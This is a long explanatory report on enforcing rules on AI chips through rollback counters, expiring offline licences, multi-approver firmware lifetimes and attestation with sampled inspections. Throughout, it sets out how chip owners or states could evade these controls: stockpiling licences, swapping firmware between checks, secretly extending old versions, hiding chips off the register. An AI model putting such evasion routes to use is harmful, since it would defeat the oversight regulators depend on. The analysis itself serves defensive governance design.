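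At the end of April, Nvidia announced that new cards would require the replacement driver, number 466.27. Nvidia develops several branches of its driver in parallel, so 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number. A card that refused only drivers numbered below 466.27 would have accepted the faulty one. Rollback protection should therefore compare a number separate from the release number that customers see, as it does on DRIVE chips, and the vendor should raise that number only to exclude older versions.

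Nvidia didn't explain how the new cards enforced the requirement. AnandTech guessed that the company had blown a fuse or two at the factory so that the cards would reject the older BIOS, and that the newer BIOS required a newer driver. If so, the rollback protection worked as intended on new cards but didn't cover those already sold. Later that spring, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced the reduced mining speed for three more models, again only on newly manufactured cards.

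The revised RTX 3060 had the same name and labels as the original, so a buyer couldn't tell which one was in the box. Two AI chips of the same model could similarly accept different firmware because they left the factory in different months. An auditor would have to check the counter on each chip, or at least on a sample from each production period.

### What chipmakers document for AI chips

Nvidia's 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. A separate security controller on the card, the CEC, provides all three. It checks the card's firmware memory before letting the main chip boot from it. It also supports remote attestation and the recovery of damaged firmware.

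The brief covers all this in a few lines and doesn't explain what the counter is set to when a card leaves the factory, or who can raise it afterwards. It also describes a check on firmware stored on the card, but a licence check or usage limit would probably be in the control firmware that the host supplies at each start. An H100 could therefore reject an old version of its stored firmware and still accept an old version of the control firmware. Nvidia may well protect both, but a regulator should get the company to confirm it.

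Cards that look alike can also differ in their security hardware. When the controller chips ran short, Nvidia began selling the A100 and five other cards from the older Ampere generation in versions that lack them. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that these cards keep secure boot and rollback protection, which the main chip can provide by itself, but lose attestation and key revocation. Such a card could refuse old firmware, but its owner would have no signed report to prove it. The part number distinguishes the two versions, so an inventory of chips should record it.

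Product documents are sometimes ambiguous about whether the hardware blocks older firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers systems that protect data while the chip is processing it, warns users of Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported." This could mean that the chip refuses the older firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help customers who install it, which wouldn't stop an owner who wants to avoid a restriction.

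The evidence on the newer Blackwell generation is mixed. Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), a datasheet for one server card, lists secure boot with a root of trust, a built-in component that anchors the other security checks, but secure boot doesn't imply rollback protection. Nvidia's firmware guide for the DGX B200 (2025), a server built around Blackwell chips, has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade that mentions no minimum version. However, Nvidia's guide for H100 and H200 servers has a chapter with the same title, even though the H100 has documented rollback protection. A server can have both a forced downgrade option and rollback protection because its management software can install an old version that the chip then won't start. Downgrades would also work normally for any version at or above the minimum set by the chip's counter.

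Nvidia has made at least one component of the DGX B200 harder to downgrade. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues*, once the owner installs firmware package 26.07.1, a retimer can't return to an earlier package. Retimers clean up signals travelling between chips and are unlikely to hold a restriction on AI work, so this is not evidence about the B200's main chips.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, lets users downgrade the firmware on its older MI200 accelerators. Its firmware tool installs the latest version by default, but users can select an earlier one instead (AMD, 2025).

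A regulator could settle most of these questions by testing. The vendor has every release it has signed for a chip, including the firmware that the host supplies. The vendor could set a few sample chips to the intended minimum version and try to start each release on them while an independent auditor watches. If a release starts without the restriction, either the counter is too low or the check doesn't cover that part of the firmware. The test should include internal and developer releases, since the driver that undid the mining limit was one of those.

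### When an update turns out to be faulty

Vendors offer downgrades because updates sometimes cause problems. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a firmware bug that made Blackwell chips hang after running continuously for more than 60 days. A bug like that can easily go undetected in testing before release, and owners may not notice it until months after installing the update.

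Suppose version 5 in the example had such a fault and the counter was already at 5. The owner could not go back to version 4, or to version 3, which had worked well. Every chip would keep hanging, or need regular restarts, until the vendor produced version 6. The fix would take longer to reach an isolated site because someone would have to carry the new version in. A company with thousands of chips in commercial use has good reason to worry about this, and may resist raising the counter even if it does not object to the restriction.

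The vendor can reduce this drawback by raising the counter only as far as necessary, which is just above the last version that lacks the restriction or lets the owner defeat it. If versions 5, 6 and 7 are all sound, the counter can stay at 5 and the owner can move freely among the three. Raising the counter less often also uses fewer fuses. The most difficult period is just after an urgent repair, when the chip accepts only one version and nobody has much experience with it.

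The vendor could wait before raising the counter. A delay of 90 days would have given owners time to discover a fault that appears after 60 and go back to the previous version. But the flawed version also stays usable for those 90 days, and someone still has to raise the counter afterwards. Waiting is reasonable for a cloud company that the vendor can reach at any time, but it is a poor choice at an isolated site where inspectors attend the update, because they may not get another chance to see the counter go up.

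The vendor could also reissue old code under a new version number. Version 3 never had the flaw that appeared in version 4, so the vendor could sign the same code again as version 6, and a chip with its counter at 5 would accept it. The vendor would first have to check that version 3 had no other known weaknesses. This takes time if the vendor starts only after customers report problems, so it would be better to prepare the reissued version in advance and release it with the repair. Owners would then have two permitted versions from the first day, and less reason to object when the vendor raises the counter.

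Some owners will still worry about who controls the counter. Anyone able to raise it above every existing version could stop a chip from starting until the vendor signed a release with a high enough number. DRIVE chips can guard against this by locking the fuses before the operating system takes over, which Nvidia describes as a defence against "malicious over-ratcheting." The lock doesn't protect an owner from the vendor, which could raise the counter and then offer only firmware that the owner doesn't want. Foreign buyers who are already wary of the vendor's updates will worry more about one that can't be undone. The regulator could commit in writing to such buyers that the vendor will raise the counter only to exclude a version with a named defect, and that independent reviewers will confirm the defect first.

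## Making permission to run expire on chips that are never updated

A minimum-version counter has no effect if the owner never installs updates, because the counter never goes up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for secure add-on hardware, points out that the owner can also block any order telling the chip to stop, because the owner controls what information reaches it. A remote off-switch is therefore reliable only if the chip needs regular permission to keep running and the authority can decline to renew that permission.

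With expiry, a chip stops running unless it receives fresh approval, so an owner who isolates the chip also cuts off the approvals it needs. Either an offline licence or the firmware version can expire. A version's update lifetime is the period after which it stops working unless the owner replaces the version or someone extends the period.

Expiry works only on chips whose firmware or circuits already include it. An H100 that still runs firmware from before any licensing scheme will never check for a licence. Rollback protection also has to block every version without the expiry check, or the owner could reinstall one. For chips already sold, the regulator therefore needs the owner's cooperation once, to install the first version that expires. After that, an owner who ignores the regulator eventually loses the use of the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that a significant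 share of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any such scheme during the transition, and predicts that this share will shrink only as new chips spread.

### Petrie's offline licence

Petrie designed his 2024 licence to be as simple as possible, so that a vendor could add it to existing chips through firmware. The licence is a small file with four fields.

| Field | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
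|---|---|---|
| Allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles | The amount is reasonable, for example not negative | A malformed licence that grants far too much use |
| Chip identifier | It matches this chip | One licence unlocking many chips |
| Licence number | It is higher than any number this chip has already used | The same licence working twice |
| Regulator's signature | It matches the contents and the regulator's public key | Forged or edited licences |

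Once secure boot has finished, the process runs as follows:

1. The chip searches its permanent memory for a licence that passes all four checks. Petrie suggests storing several there, so that work can continue when one runs out.
2. If the chip finds no valid licence, it reports an error, asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to its usage meter. Because the recording comes first, an owner who cuts the power between the two actions loses a licence and gains nothing.
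4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie would prefer that the regulator rather than the vendor decide who gets a licence, because the vendor would want to avoid the bad publicity that comes from refusing customers. The regulator would also sign the licences, and the vendor could distribute the files from its existing servers.

None of this requires the chip to be online. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests carrying licences into an isolated site on a physical drive, and making renewal depend on reports of the chips' activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows delivery on physical media, and describes the scheme as a pause button that governments could use after the chips are in service. A site with 10,000 chips needs 10,000 separate files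 for each round of renewals, but each file holds only three numbers and a signature, so they would all fit on one cheap memory stick. Loading them by hand would be impractical, so the owner would need software to send each file to the right chip.

### How long a licence lasts

The size of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip by refusing to renew. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it lasts

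10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

Slowing the chip stretches the licence over more days, but the owner gets no more work out of it.

A chip that runs on expiring licences has to record which ones it has used. Petrie prefers to record them in fuses, and the simplest way is to blow one fuse for each licence. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, so weekly licences could use them up. To cover five years (1,826 days), a chip with 100 spare fuses needs licences that last about 18 days each.

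| Spare fuses | Days each licence must last, over five years | Clock cycles per licence at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 18 | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| About 270 | 6.8 | 10^15 |
| 1,826 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^14 |

If a chip has only ten spare fuses, an owner who had just loaded a licence could keep computing for six months after the regulator cut off renewals, which is too long for an emergency. Daily licences would need far more fuses than Petrie expects to find on an existing chip, but new chips could have more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuits, and one version of its design allows 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years.

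These figures assume that the chip never loses power. In Petrie's design, whatever remains of a licence is lost when the chip switches off. If the owner of a chip with 18-day licences restarts it every 30 days, each 30-day period uses two licences, with six days of the second lost, and the 100 fuses last about four years instead of five. Chips in a data centre with an unreliable power supply would run out of fuses sooner. The vendor also has to decide whether a chip with no fuses left stops for good or starts accepting licences it can't record. Stopping is safer for the regulator, but the owner should know about it before buying.

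Keeping the meter's reading through a restart would avoid the waste. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying it to non-volatile memory, perhaps every hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest reading if the power fails. The owner must not be able to change that memory or restore an earlier copy. Petrie left this feature out because existing chips may not have memory that secure.

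If the chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie proposes that it instead generate a request containing random data at each start. The owner passes the request to the regulator, who signs a licence that answers only that request. Old licences won't work for new requests, so the chip doesn't need to store anything between starts. The drawback is that every restart requires an answer from the regulator. At a site where a courier brings licences once a week, a brief power cut could leave the chips idle for days.

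### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

The increasing licence numbers prevent reuse, but they also require the owner to load licences in order. A chip that has used licence 12 will reject licence 11, even if licence 11 was never used.

The chip's identifier must be very hard to change. Otherwise, an owner could give a thousand chips the same identifier and unlock them all with one licence. Petrie suggests that a chip without a permanent identifier could generate a random one and keep it in secure memory.

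Stockpiling is harder to prevent because a licence that counts clock cycles doesn't expire on a set date. An owner who receives a year's worth of licences in advance can ignore the regulator for a year. Issuing one licence a week may not prevent this because, as Petrie and Aarne note, an owner can secretly leave chips unused to save up running time. An owner who leaves 1,000 chips idle for a year while collecting weekly licences can then run them all for a year, and nobody can revoke that permission.

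Petrie proposes issuing a new licence only after the chip has signed a report showing that it used the previous ones. The owner of an isolated site could carry these reports out along with the next request. If each chip may hold one licence in use and one spare, and each licence lasts 10^15 cycles, a chip that runs continuously can work for at most about two weeks after the regulator refuses a new one. Some chips will sit idle for legitimate reasons, such as repairs, and the regulator would send them no new licences until they had used the ones they had.

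O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which keeps the date instead of counting the chip's cycles. A licence could then specify a last day for activation, after which hoarded licences would be useless. Existing chips may not have a clock secure enough for this, so Petrie's usage reports are better for a scheme that has to start soon.

The usage meter needs protection too. Vendors built the activity counters on today's AI chips to help programmers find faults, and users can directly reset them, according to O'Gara and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers adapting these counters the weakest way to meter a hostile owner's chips. Petrie would have a chip compare several readings and discard the rest of its allowance if they disagree, since an alarm without consequences would not deter anyone. He is vaguer about how to protect the mechanism that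 halts the chip, because that depends on how the vendor builds it. An auditor should therefore ask to see a chip use up its allowance under a real workload and stop.

Estimates of how soon this could work differ. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware-based licensing could be in use within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classes hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari takes the more conservative view where sources disagree, and Petrie's estimate covers a minimal version that would not withstand a determined physical attack. Even so, a regulator shouldn't base a deadline on Petrie's timetable until a vendor has demonstrated the mechanism on a real chip.

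### Licences that require an update

A licence of this kind doesn't control which firmware a chip runs, so an owner could renew it every week and never install a security fix. Petrie and Aarne address this by having each licence specify a minimum firmware version. The chip stops if it has run too long without a licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows.

In the earlier example with five versions, version 3 introduced the restriction, version 4 contained a flaw and version 5 repaired it. Once the regulator learns of the flaw, it can issue only licences that require version 5. A chip on version 3 or 4 will not run with these licences, so the owner has to update before the current allowance runs out. The owner can ignore a request to raise the counter, but needs the licence that carries this requirement. Old licences that require only version 3 would still work on a chip that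 hasn't been updated, so an owner with a stockpile of them can delay updating, just as a stockpile delays the effect of the regulator refusing new licences.

One weakness is that the old firmware has to enforce all this. If the flaw in version 4 lets the owner switch off the licence check itself, the chip will keep running without a licence, and requiring version 5 will have no effect. The owner can also keep studying a chip after it has stopped. But the stopped chip does no useful work for the owner in the meantime, and expiry works well against flaws that leave the licence check intact.

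Petrie and Aarne point out that licences lasting three months let an owner ignore a new rule for that long, while very frequent renewals burden the people who run the chips. They suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to travelling in one direction. An isolated site could then receive licences constantly without risking a leak of secrets. In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware security for AI, Davidad proposed sending new rules this way as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency.

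Sending rules every ten minutes is sensible, but a licence that lasted only ten minutes would be dangerous because a brief fault in the link would halt a whole data centre. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends that licences stay valid long enough to restore contact by other means, for example several days. An owner who deliberately blocks the link could also keep running the chips until the licence expires. For a site that relies on couriers, the shortest practical period is probably a few weeks.

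Licences also depend on the regulator's signing key. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, so that stealing one key isn't enough to forge a licence. Thieves who obtain enough keys can still issue licences for the existing firmware indefinitely. The regulator can't stop them by switching to a new key, because the public key used to check licences is in the firmware, and an owner with a supply of forged licences has no reason to install a new version. If the firmware has its own expiry date, protected by the vendor's signature, forged licences can't keep it running past that date.

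### Firmware with an expiry date

Aarne and Petrie examine how firmware of this kind could contain the rules of an international agreement on AI. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each new version. Each version specifies its lifetime, for example three months, and a clock in the device tracks the time. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by the end of that period, the device locks down. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version.

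The suggested lifetime for the first firmware versions is about one month, so that fixes for early bugs reach every chip quickly. Approvers could lengthen it as the firmware matured and shorten it again if AI began to change faster than the rules. The same scheme could work within one country, with the vendor and the regulator as approvers.

For a wary buyer, an update lifetime has an advantage over a licence. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains, a set of rules is generally the same for everyone, so whoever writes it can't easily single out one owner. A licence is specific to a chip, and the issuer can refuse it to a particular company or country. A regulator needs that power to stop stolen or smuggled chips, but not to make sure every chip has the latest rules.

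Shorter lifetimes require more releases. Over five years, a three-month lifetime requires up to 20 versions and a one-month lifetime up to 60. If each release has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, the illustrative figure used earlier, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 releases has such a flaw, and expiry would push owners to install that release. Approvers can avoid some of this risk by extending the lifetime of a version that works well instead of replacing it on schedule.

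The clock is the part most likely to cause trouble. If an owner could make it run at half speed, a three-month permission would last six months. O'Gara and colleagues say that temperature changes and interference with the power supply can disturb a clock, and suggest using sensors to trigger protective measures, such as deleting the chip's keys, when readings look wrong. A cycle counter would be simpler, but it stops when the chip is off, so the permission on an unused chip would never expire.

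A clock also needs power while the chip is being shipped or stored. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside a protective enclosure, possibly with a small inner battery that responds if somebody removes a larger outer one. If the clock loses power, the chip can't determine how much time has passed, and the safe choice is to treat its firmware as expired. An honest owner's chip would also be locked on arrival if it spent four months in a warehouse with firmware that expires after three months, so a locked chip must still be able to check and install an update.

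### When a state delays its update

Suppose the approvers agree on a stricter rule and sign the new firmware on 1 March. Most states install it within days, but one delays without telling the others. Until it updates, it is the only state that can still do what the new rule forbids.

Aarne and Petrie raise this problem when they consider an alternative to expiry, in which states would report which version their chips were running and face retaliation if they fell behind. Rollback protection would stop a state from reporting the update and then undoing it, but it can't make a state install the update on time.

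Expiry limits the delay. If the old version took effect on 1 January with a three-month lifetime, it stops working around 1 April, and the late state gains about a month. At worst, a new rule arrives just after an extension, and the late state gains almost three months. Shorter lifetimes reduce this advantage but require more frequent deliveries to isolated sites. The approvers could also write a start date into the new firmware, so that the stricter rule took effect everywhere on the day the old version expired. Nobody would then gain by waiting, but the rule would start later for everyone, which would be hard to accept if it was a response to an urgent danger.

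### When an approver secretly extends the old version

Extensions are useful when approvers can't agree on a new version, but they also let an approver cheat. It could sign the stricter firmware in public and secretly sign an extension of the old firmware for some of its own data centres. A chip that receives the extension cannot detect that a newer version exists. If an extension needs only one signature, the approver can repeat this every three months indefinitely.

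Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies, which could work together. One is to require more signatures for an extension, so that a cheating state needs accomplices. This makes it easier to block an extension that everyone needs. With *n* approvers and *m* signatures required, any *m* of them can extend the old version in secret, and any *n* − *m* + 1 can prevent an extension. For three approvers, the numbers are:

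| Signatures required to extend | Approvers needed to extend secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so making secret extensions harder makes blocking easier by the same amount. More approvers could make both harder. With five approvers and three signatures required, it takes three states to secretly extend permission or to block an extension, but five states will also take longer to agree.

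Another remedy is attestation, which requires chips to report their firmware version. If they also can't go back to an earlier version, any chip whose permission to run had been secretly extended would show up in the reports. But a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Attestation therefore has to be combined with a reliable count of all the chips, and a state that loses a suspicious number should have to explain why.

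The approvers could also make it impossible to sign conflicting files. Each would keep its signing key inside a secure processor like the one already described, which numbers and records everything it signs. The processor would refuse to sign an extension whose dates overlapped with those of a newer version. This would deal with the cheating directly, without giving anyone more power to block extensions. However, every state would have to trust a device in a rival's building. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

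### When approvers can't agree

If every approver must sign each new version and nobody can extend the old one, a single refusal will eventually lock every chip covered by the agreement. An approver could demand concessions by threatening to refuse. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. That state could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, while its own kept running.

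Letting a single approver extend the current version removes this threat almost entirely, because the chips would lock only if every approver refused. But it also makes secret extensions easiest. If two of three approvers must sign, no state can cheat or block an extension alone, but two can together make demands of the third. A single signature would be better if the secure signing processors worked, but until they do, requiring two of three seems the more defensible compromise.

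The approvers could also accept the veto. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome it, because AI development would continue only with the consent of all the major powers. They think this would be most feasible if the veto covered chips used for AI research but not those that run finished AI systems, particularly in critical services. The firmware would have to distinguish the two uses, and a state in a crisis may not trust it to do so correctly.

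Many governments may reject this arrangement. Ansari classes remote disablement as politically speculative because many states will not accept someone else holding that power over their chips. Sharing the power among several countries may make it more acceptable, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share it.

### What a chip can still do after expiry

An expired chip could fall back to a restrictive set of permissions that nobody can withdraw, instead of stopping completely. Missing a renewal would then be a serious loss for the owner but not a disaster, and a threat to let everyone's firmware expire would be less effective.

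The simplest fallback is to slow the chip down. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. An owner with 100,000 expired chips would have roughly the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones, and probably less, because splitting a job among so many slow chips is inefficient. This would be enough for a good deal of ordinary work but would make training a leading AI model very slow. An owner with a million expired chips would have roughly the computing power of 10,000 licensed ones, so a fixed percentage leaves the largest owners with the most computing power.

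*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes permissions that depend on how the chips are used. A chip whose permission had expired could still work in a small cluster if it could confirm that the cluster's outside connection was too slow for the cluster to be part of a larger one. It could also run programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a well-known AI model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. If the authorities signed most popular models, many chips that serve AI to the public might never need a licence, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models.

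A permission that nobody can withdraw can't be reliably corrected either. An owner who prefers the fallback can let the firmware expire and refuse every later fix, so a flaw in the fallback brings back the original problem of chips that are never updated. The authorities also couldn't take back their signature on a model they had approved as safe if it turned out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne find it hard to decide how much the fallback should allow, since a generous one weakens the regulator and a very strict one is hardly better for the owner than a dead chip. They expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology. Slowing the chip to a fixed speed is a more realistic place to start, because the firmware doesn't have to recognise clusters or programs.

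Owners may also want limits on the restrictions that future firmware can impose. Davidad argued that the authorities should have no secret way to shut down an owner's chips, and that an update should be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future restriction. In his design, changing the list of approvers could turn a scheme run by one country into an international one without new hardware. Limits on future firmware are easiest to keep when they are simple, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise technical test for a rule such as "don't disadvantage any particular state."

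A regulator could simply promise never to tighten the rules. Chips would ship with strict limits, and later firmware would relax them as evidence of safety accumulated. The rules could then be enforced without expiry, because an owner who never installed an update would stay under the strictest limits. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this after a major AI accident, when nobody yet knew how large the danger was. But the regulator could not add restrictions later or force owners to fix a flaw in the original firmware. Almost all of the world's computing power would also still be in older chips without these limits when the first restricted chips went on sale.

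## Checking which firmware a chip is running

An expiry date forces updates only on chips whose firmware already has one. For every other chip, the regulator has to find out which firmware version is running, and shouldn't have to rely on the owner's word. Attestation, a signed report from the chip, is better evidence. It works well when someone can query the chip at any time, but owners can change the firmware between checks, and nobody outside an isolated site can query the chips there.

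### How an attestation exchange works

Suppose a regulator wants to know which firmware chip number 4,821 is running. The exchange has five steps:

1. The regulator sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip retrieves the measurement it made at its last start-up. To make it, the chip computed a hash of each piece of firmware before running that piece, and combined the hashes into one number.
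3. The chip writes a report containing its identifier, the challenge and the measurement, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The regulator checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the vendor has certified, and confirms that the report contains the right challenge.
5. The regulator compares the measurement with a list of reference values, the measurements that a correct start-up of each version produces.

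If *H* is the hash function and *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the pieces of firmware, the chip computes *M*₁ = *H*(0, *F*₁), then *M*₂ = *H*(*M*₁, *F*₂), then *M*₃ = *H*(*M*₂, *F*₃). Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any piece, or the order in which they load, changes the final value. The regulator can check a large body of firmware by comparing that value alone.

The challenge prevents an owner from replaying an old report. Without it, the owner could save a report made while the chip was running version 5, go back to version 2, and send the saved report to every regulator who asked.

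The list of reference values should cover every version the vendor has signed, including those it has withdrawn. A measurement that matches a withdrawn version then means the owner is running old firmware. One that matches nothing on the list suggests altered firmware or a release the vendor has not disclosed, and either would need a more serious investigation. The vendor normally supplies the list, so a government that distrusts the vendor cannot rely on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference values together, by emulating a correct start-up on hardware that keeps each side's code confidential.

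They also point out that firmware attests to itself, which is a basic weakness. Altered firmware that gets past secure boot may be able to report the genuine version's measurement. To rule this out, inspectors may have to strip a chip layer by layer and scan the memory that holds its firmware, ideally only the part with the earliest start-up code. This destroys the chip, so it is practical only for a small sample.

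Attestation is better at detecting old firmware than altered firmware. The vendor wrote the old version and didn't design it to deceive anyone, so its report should correctly identify it as old. The main exception is an old version with a flaw that lets the owner forge reports or change the code after the chip has measured it.

### Why the report should include the minimum-version counter

A measurement describes the firmware that the chip loaded at its last start-up. It doesn't show what the chip would accept at the next one, which depends on the minimum-version counter behind rollback protection. Petrie wanted the chip to confirm the counter's value for this reason. In the earlier example, versions 1 and 2 have no restriction, version 4 has a flaw that lets the owner switch the restriction off, and version 5 repairs it. The same measurement can then mean quite different things:

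| Loaded version | Counter | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | The chip is up to date and cannot return to an earlier version |
| 5 | 3 | The chip is up to date, but the owner can return to version 4 and use the flaw |
| 5 | 0 | The chip is up to date, but the owner can return to version 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 5 | The chip could not restart in this state, so someone has just raised the counter or the report is wrong |

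The counter also stays useful for longer than the measurement, because an owner can change the loaded firmware an hour after the check but nobody can lower the counter. If an inspector visits an isolated site once and collects signed proof that every counter is at 5, that proof still rules out versions 1 to 4 several years later, as long as rollback protection works. It doesn't rule out a later version with a new flaw.

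A regulator should also ask for the report to state whether secure boot is on, whether the owner can turn it off, and whether the chip is in a test or repair mode, since such modes may bypass the restriction. Without this information, an accurate report could still give the regulator false confidence.

### What an owner can do between checks

Suppose a regulator checks each chip every 90 days on a known date, and the counter is still at 0. The owner installs version 5 the day before, passes the check, and reinstalls version 2 the day after. The chip runs without the restriction for about 88 days out of 90 and still passes every check.

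Raising the counter prevents this trick, but the owner may still be able to turn off secure boot, or install a newer version with a flaw, and then restore the approved firmware before the next check. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to show that the approved firmware has been present continuously.

#### Making secure boot permanent

Where secure boot is optional, a firmware update could remove the owner's ability to turn it off. Once installed, the update needs no network connection, so it suits an isolated site. However, the owner has to accept the update, and the regulator needs one attestation to confirm it. Vendors have tried to make secure boot permanent before, and Baker and colleagues note that attackers got around some of those attempts. A chip with permanent secure boot also still accepts old signed versions unless its anti-rollback counter is high enough to exclude them.

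#### Counting time on unapproved firmware

A chip could contain a hardware counter that goes up by one for every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. An inspector would record the count at one visit and compare it with the count at the next. Any increase would show that the owner had replaced the firmware, even if the approved version was back in place by the second visit.

This is probably the best of the four for a chip with no network connection, because the evidence stays in the chip until someone reads it. But an old version has a valid signature, so a counter that checked only signatures would miss it. The counter would also have to include time spent on any version older than the required one.

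The counter also has to be large enough not to return to zero between inspections. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter does so after about 2.5 seconds, so an owner could run the chip and try to stop when the count is back at the value the inspector last saw. A 64-bit counter would take more than 300 years to return to zero. The count also has to survive a loss of power. These features have to be built into the chip's circuits, so they are an option only for future chips.

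#### Asking at random times

The regulator could send challenges at unpredictable moments and require an answer within seconds. If restoring the approved firmware means restarting the chip, which takes longer than that, an owner running other firmware could not switch back in time. An owner who used old firmware a third of the time would have a 98 percent chance of failing at least one of ten challenges, since 1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98.

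This remedy fails at an isolated site. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that quick, randomly timed queries may be incompatible with a security air gap, the deliberate lack of any outside connection. A courier who carries in a challenge gives the owner hours or days of warning. The regulator could perhaps install its own sealed device inside the site to send the challenges and record the answers, but the owner would have to accept foreign equipment next to sensitive computers, and inspectors would still have to collect the record.

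#### Watching the power supply

Electricity meters or other sensors outside the chip could show that it has run without interruption. The reasoning is presumably that changing the firmware requires a restart. If a chip attested to version 5 in January and has not lost power or restarted since, it should still be running version 5 in March.

A meter can store its readings, so this works offline if inspectors visit and the owner cannot tamper with the meter. But a meter alone can't identify firmware, and a quick restart may be hard to see in the readings for a whole rack of servers. Baker and colleagues describe a neater version in which the inspector gives the chip a password when it starts. The approved firmware keeps the password in memory that empties when the power goes off. If the chip can return the password at the next visit, it has been on the whole time.

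Honest owners would often fail this test, because chips restart for repairs, power cuts and updates. If 300 of 10,000 chips have lost their passwords, an inspector learns little beyond which chips to examine first.

### Chips that don't answer

An isolated chip sends no report, so a regulator who looks only at the reports that arrive may not notice that it is missing. If 9,000 chips report version 5 and another 1,000 send nothing, every report the regulator receives will show compliance.

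The regulator therefore needs a register of every chip that should respond to an attestation challenge. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, which would also include chips that lack the security features needed for attestation. Such chips can't be tested by challenge, but leaving them off would make it easy to gather them in a secret data centre. For each chip, the register should record the identifier, the owner, the site, and the firmware version and counter value from its last attestation. Registration should start at the factory, because owners listing their own chips would have a reason to omit some.

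The register also needs a rule for chips that don't report, because the cause may be innocent. Chips fail, sit in warehouses or travel between sites, and some data centres are isolated for good security reasons. Baker and colleagues note that an international agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and could presume that it conceals a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. For ambiguous cases, they list milder responses to try first, including asking for clarification, running focused investigations and temporarily pausing the chips involved.

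A workable rule might require owners to declare isolated sites in advance and admit inspectors on short notice. If a chip at an undeclared site stopped reporting, its owner would have a fixed period, say 30 days, to explain why. An owner who says a chip has failed should have to produce it. Otherwise, an owner could falsely report a few hundred failures a year and move the working chips elsewhere.

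### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors at an isolated site can carry in fresh challenges and collect the signed answers. Testing every chip may take too long, but a random sample is often enough.

Suppose a site has 10,000 declared chips and 2 percent of them, or 200, run old firmware. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is compliant is 0.98. The chance that 150 randomly chosen chips are all compliant is about

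0.98^150 ≈ 0.05,

so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip on old firmware. The table shows how the necessary sample changes with the number of chips on old firmware.

| Chips on old firmware, out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | About 30 |
| 200 (2%) | About 150 |
| 100 (1%) | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | About 2,600 |
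| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample hardly depends on the size of the site. If 2 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site run old firmware, a sample of 150 is still enough. The sample size depends on how small a violation the inspectors need to find, which varies with the rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking a rule on AI development would require many compromised chips, while one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from a protected system. Sampling is therefore well suited to enforcing rules on AI development, but it is nearly useless for finding a single compromised device.

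Aarne and Petrie apply the same arithmetic to factories. If inspectors test one in 1,000 finished devices and an attacker has compromised 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. They would add other measures, such as sending devices to randomly chosen testing facilities, so that an attacker has to get past several checks.

The 95 percent figure assumes that each test is reliable. If the test misses one in five chips on old firmware, perhaps because some can forge a report, the chance of finding at least one with 150 tests falls to about 91 percent. Testing about 190 chips brings the chance back to about 95 percent. If every chip on old firmware could forge its report, testing more chips would not help.

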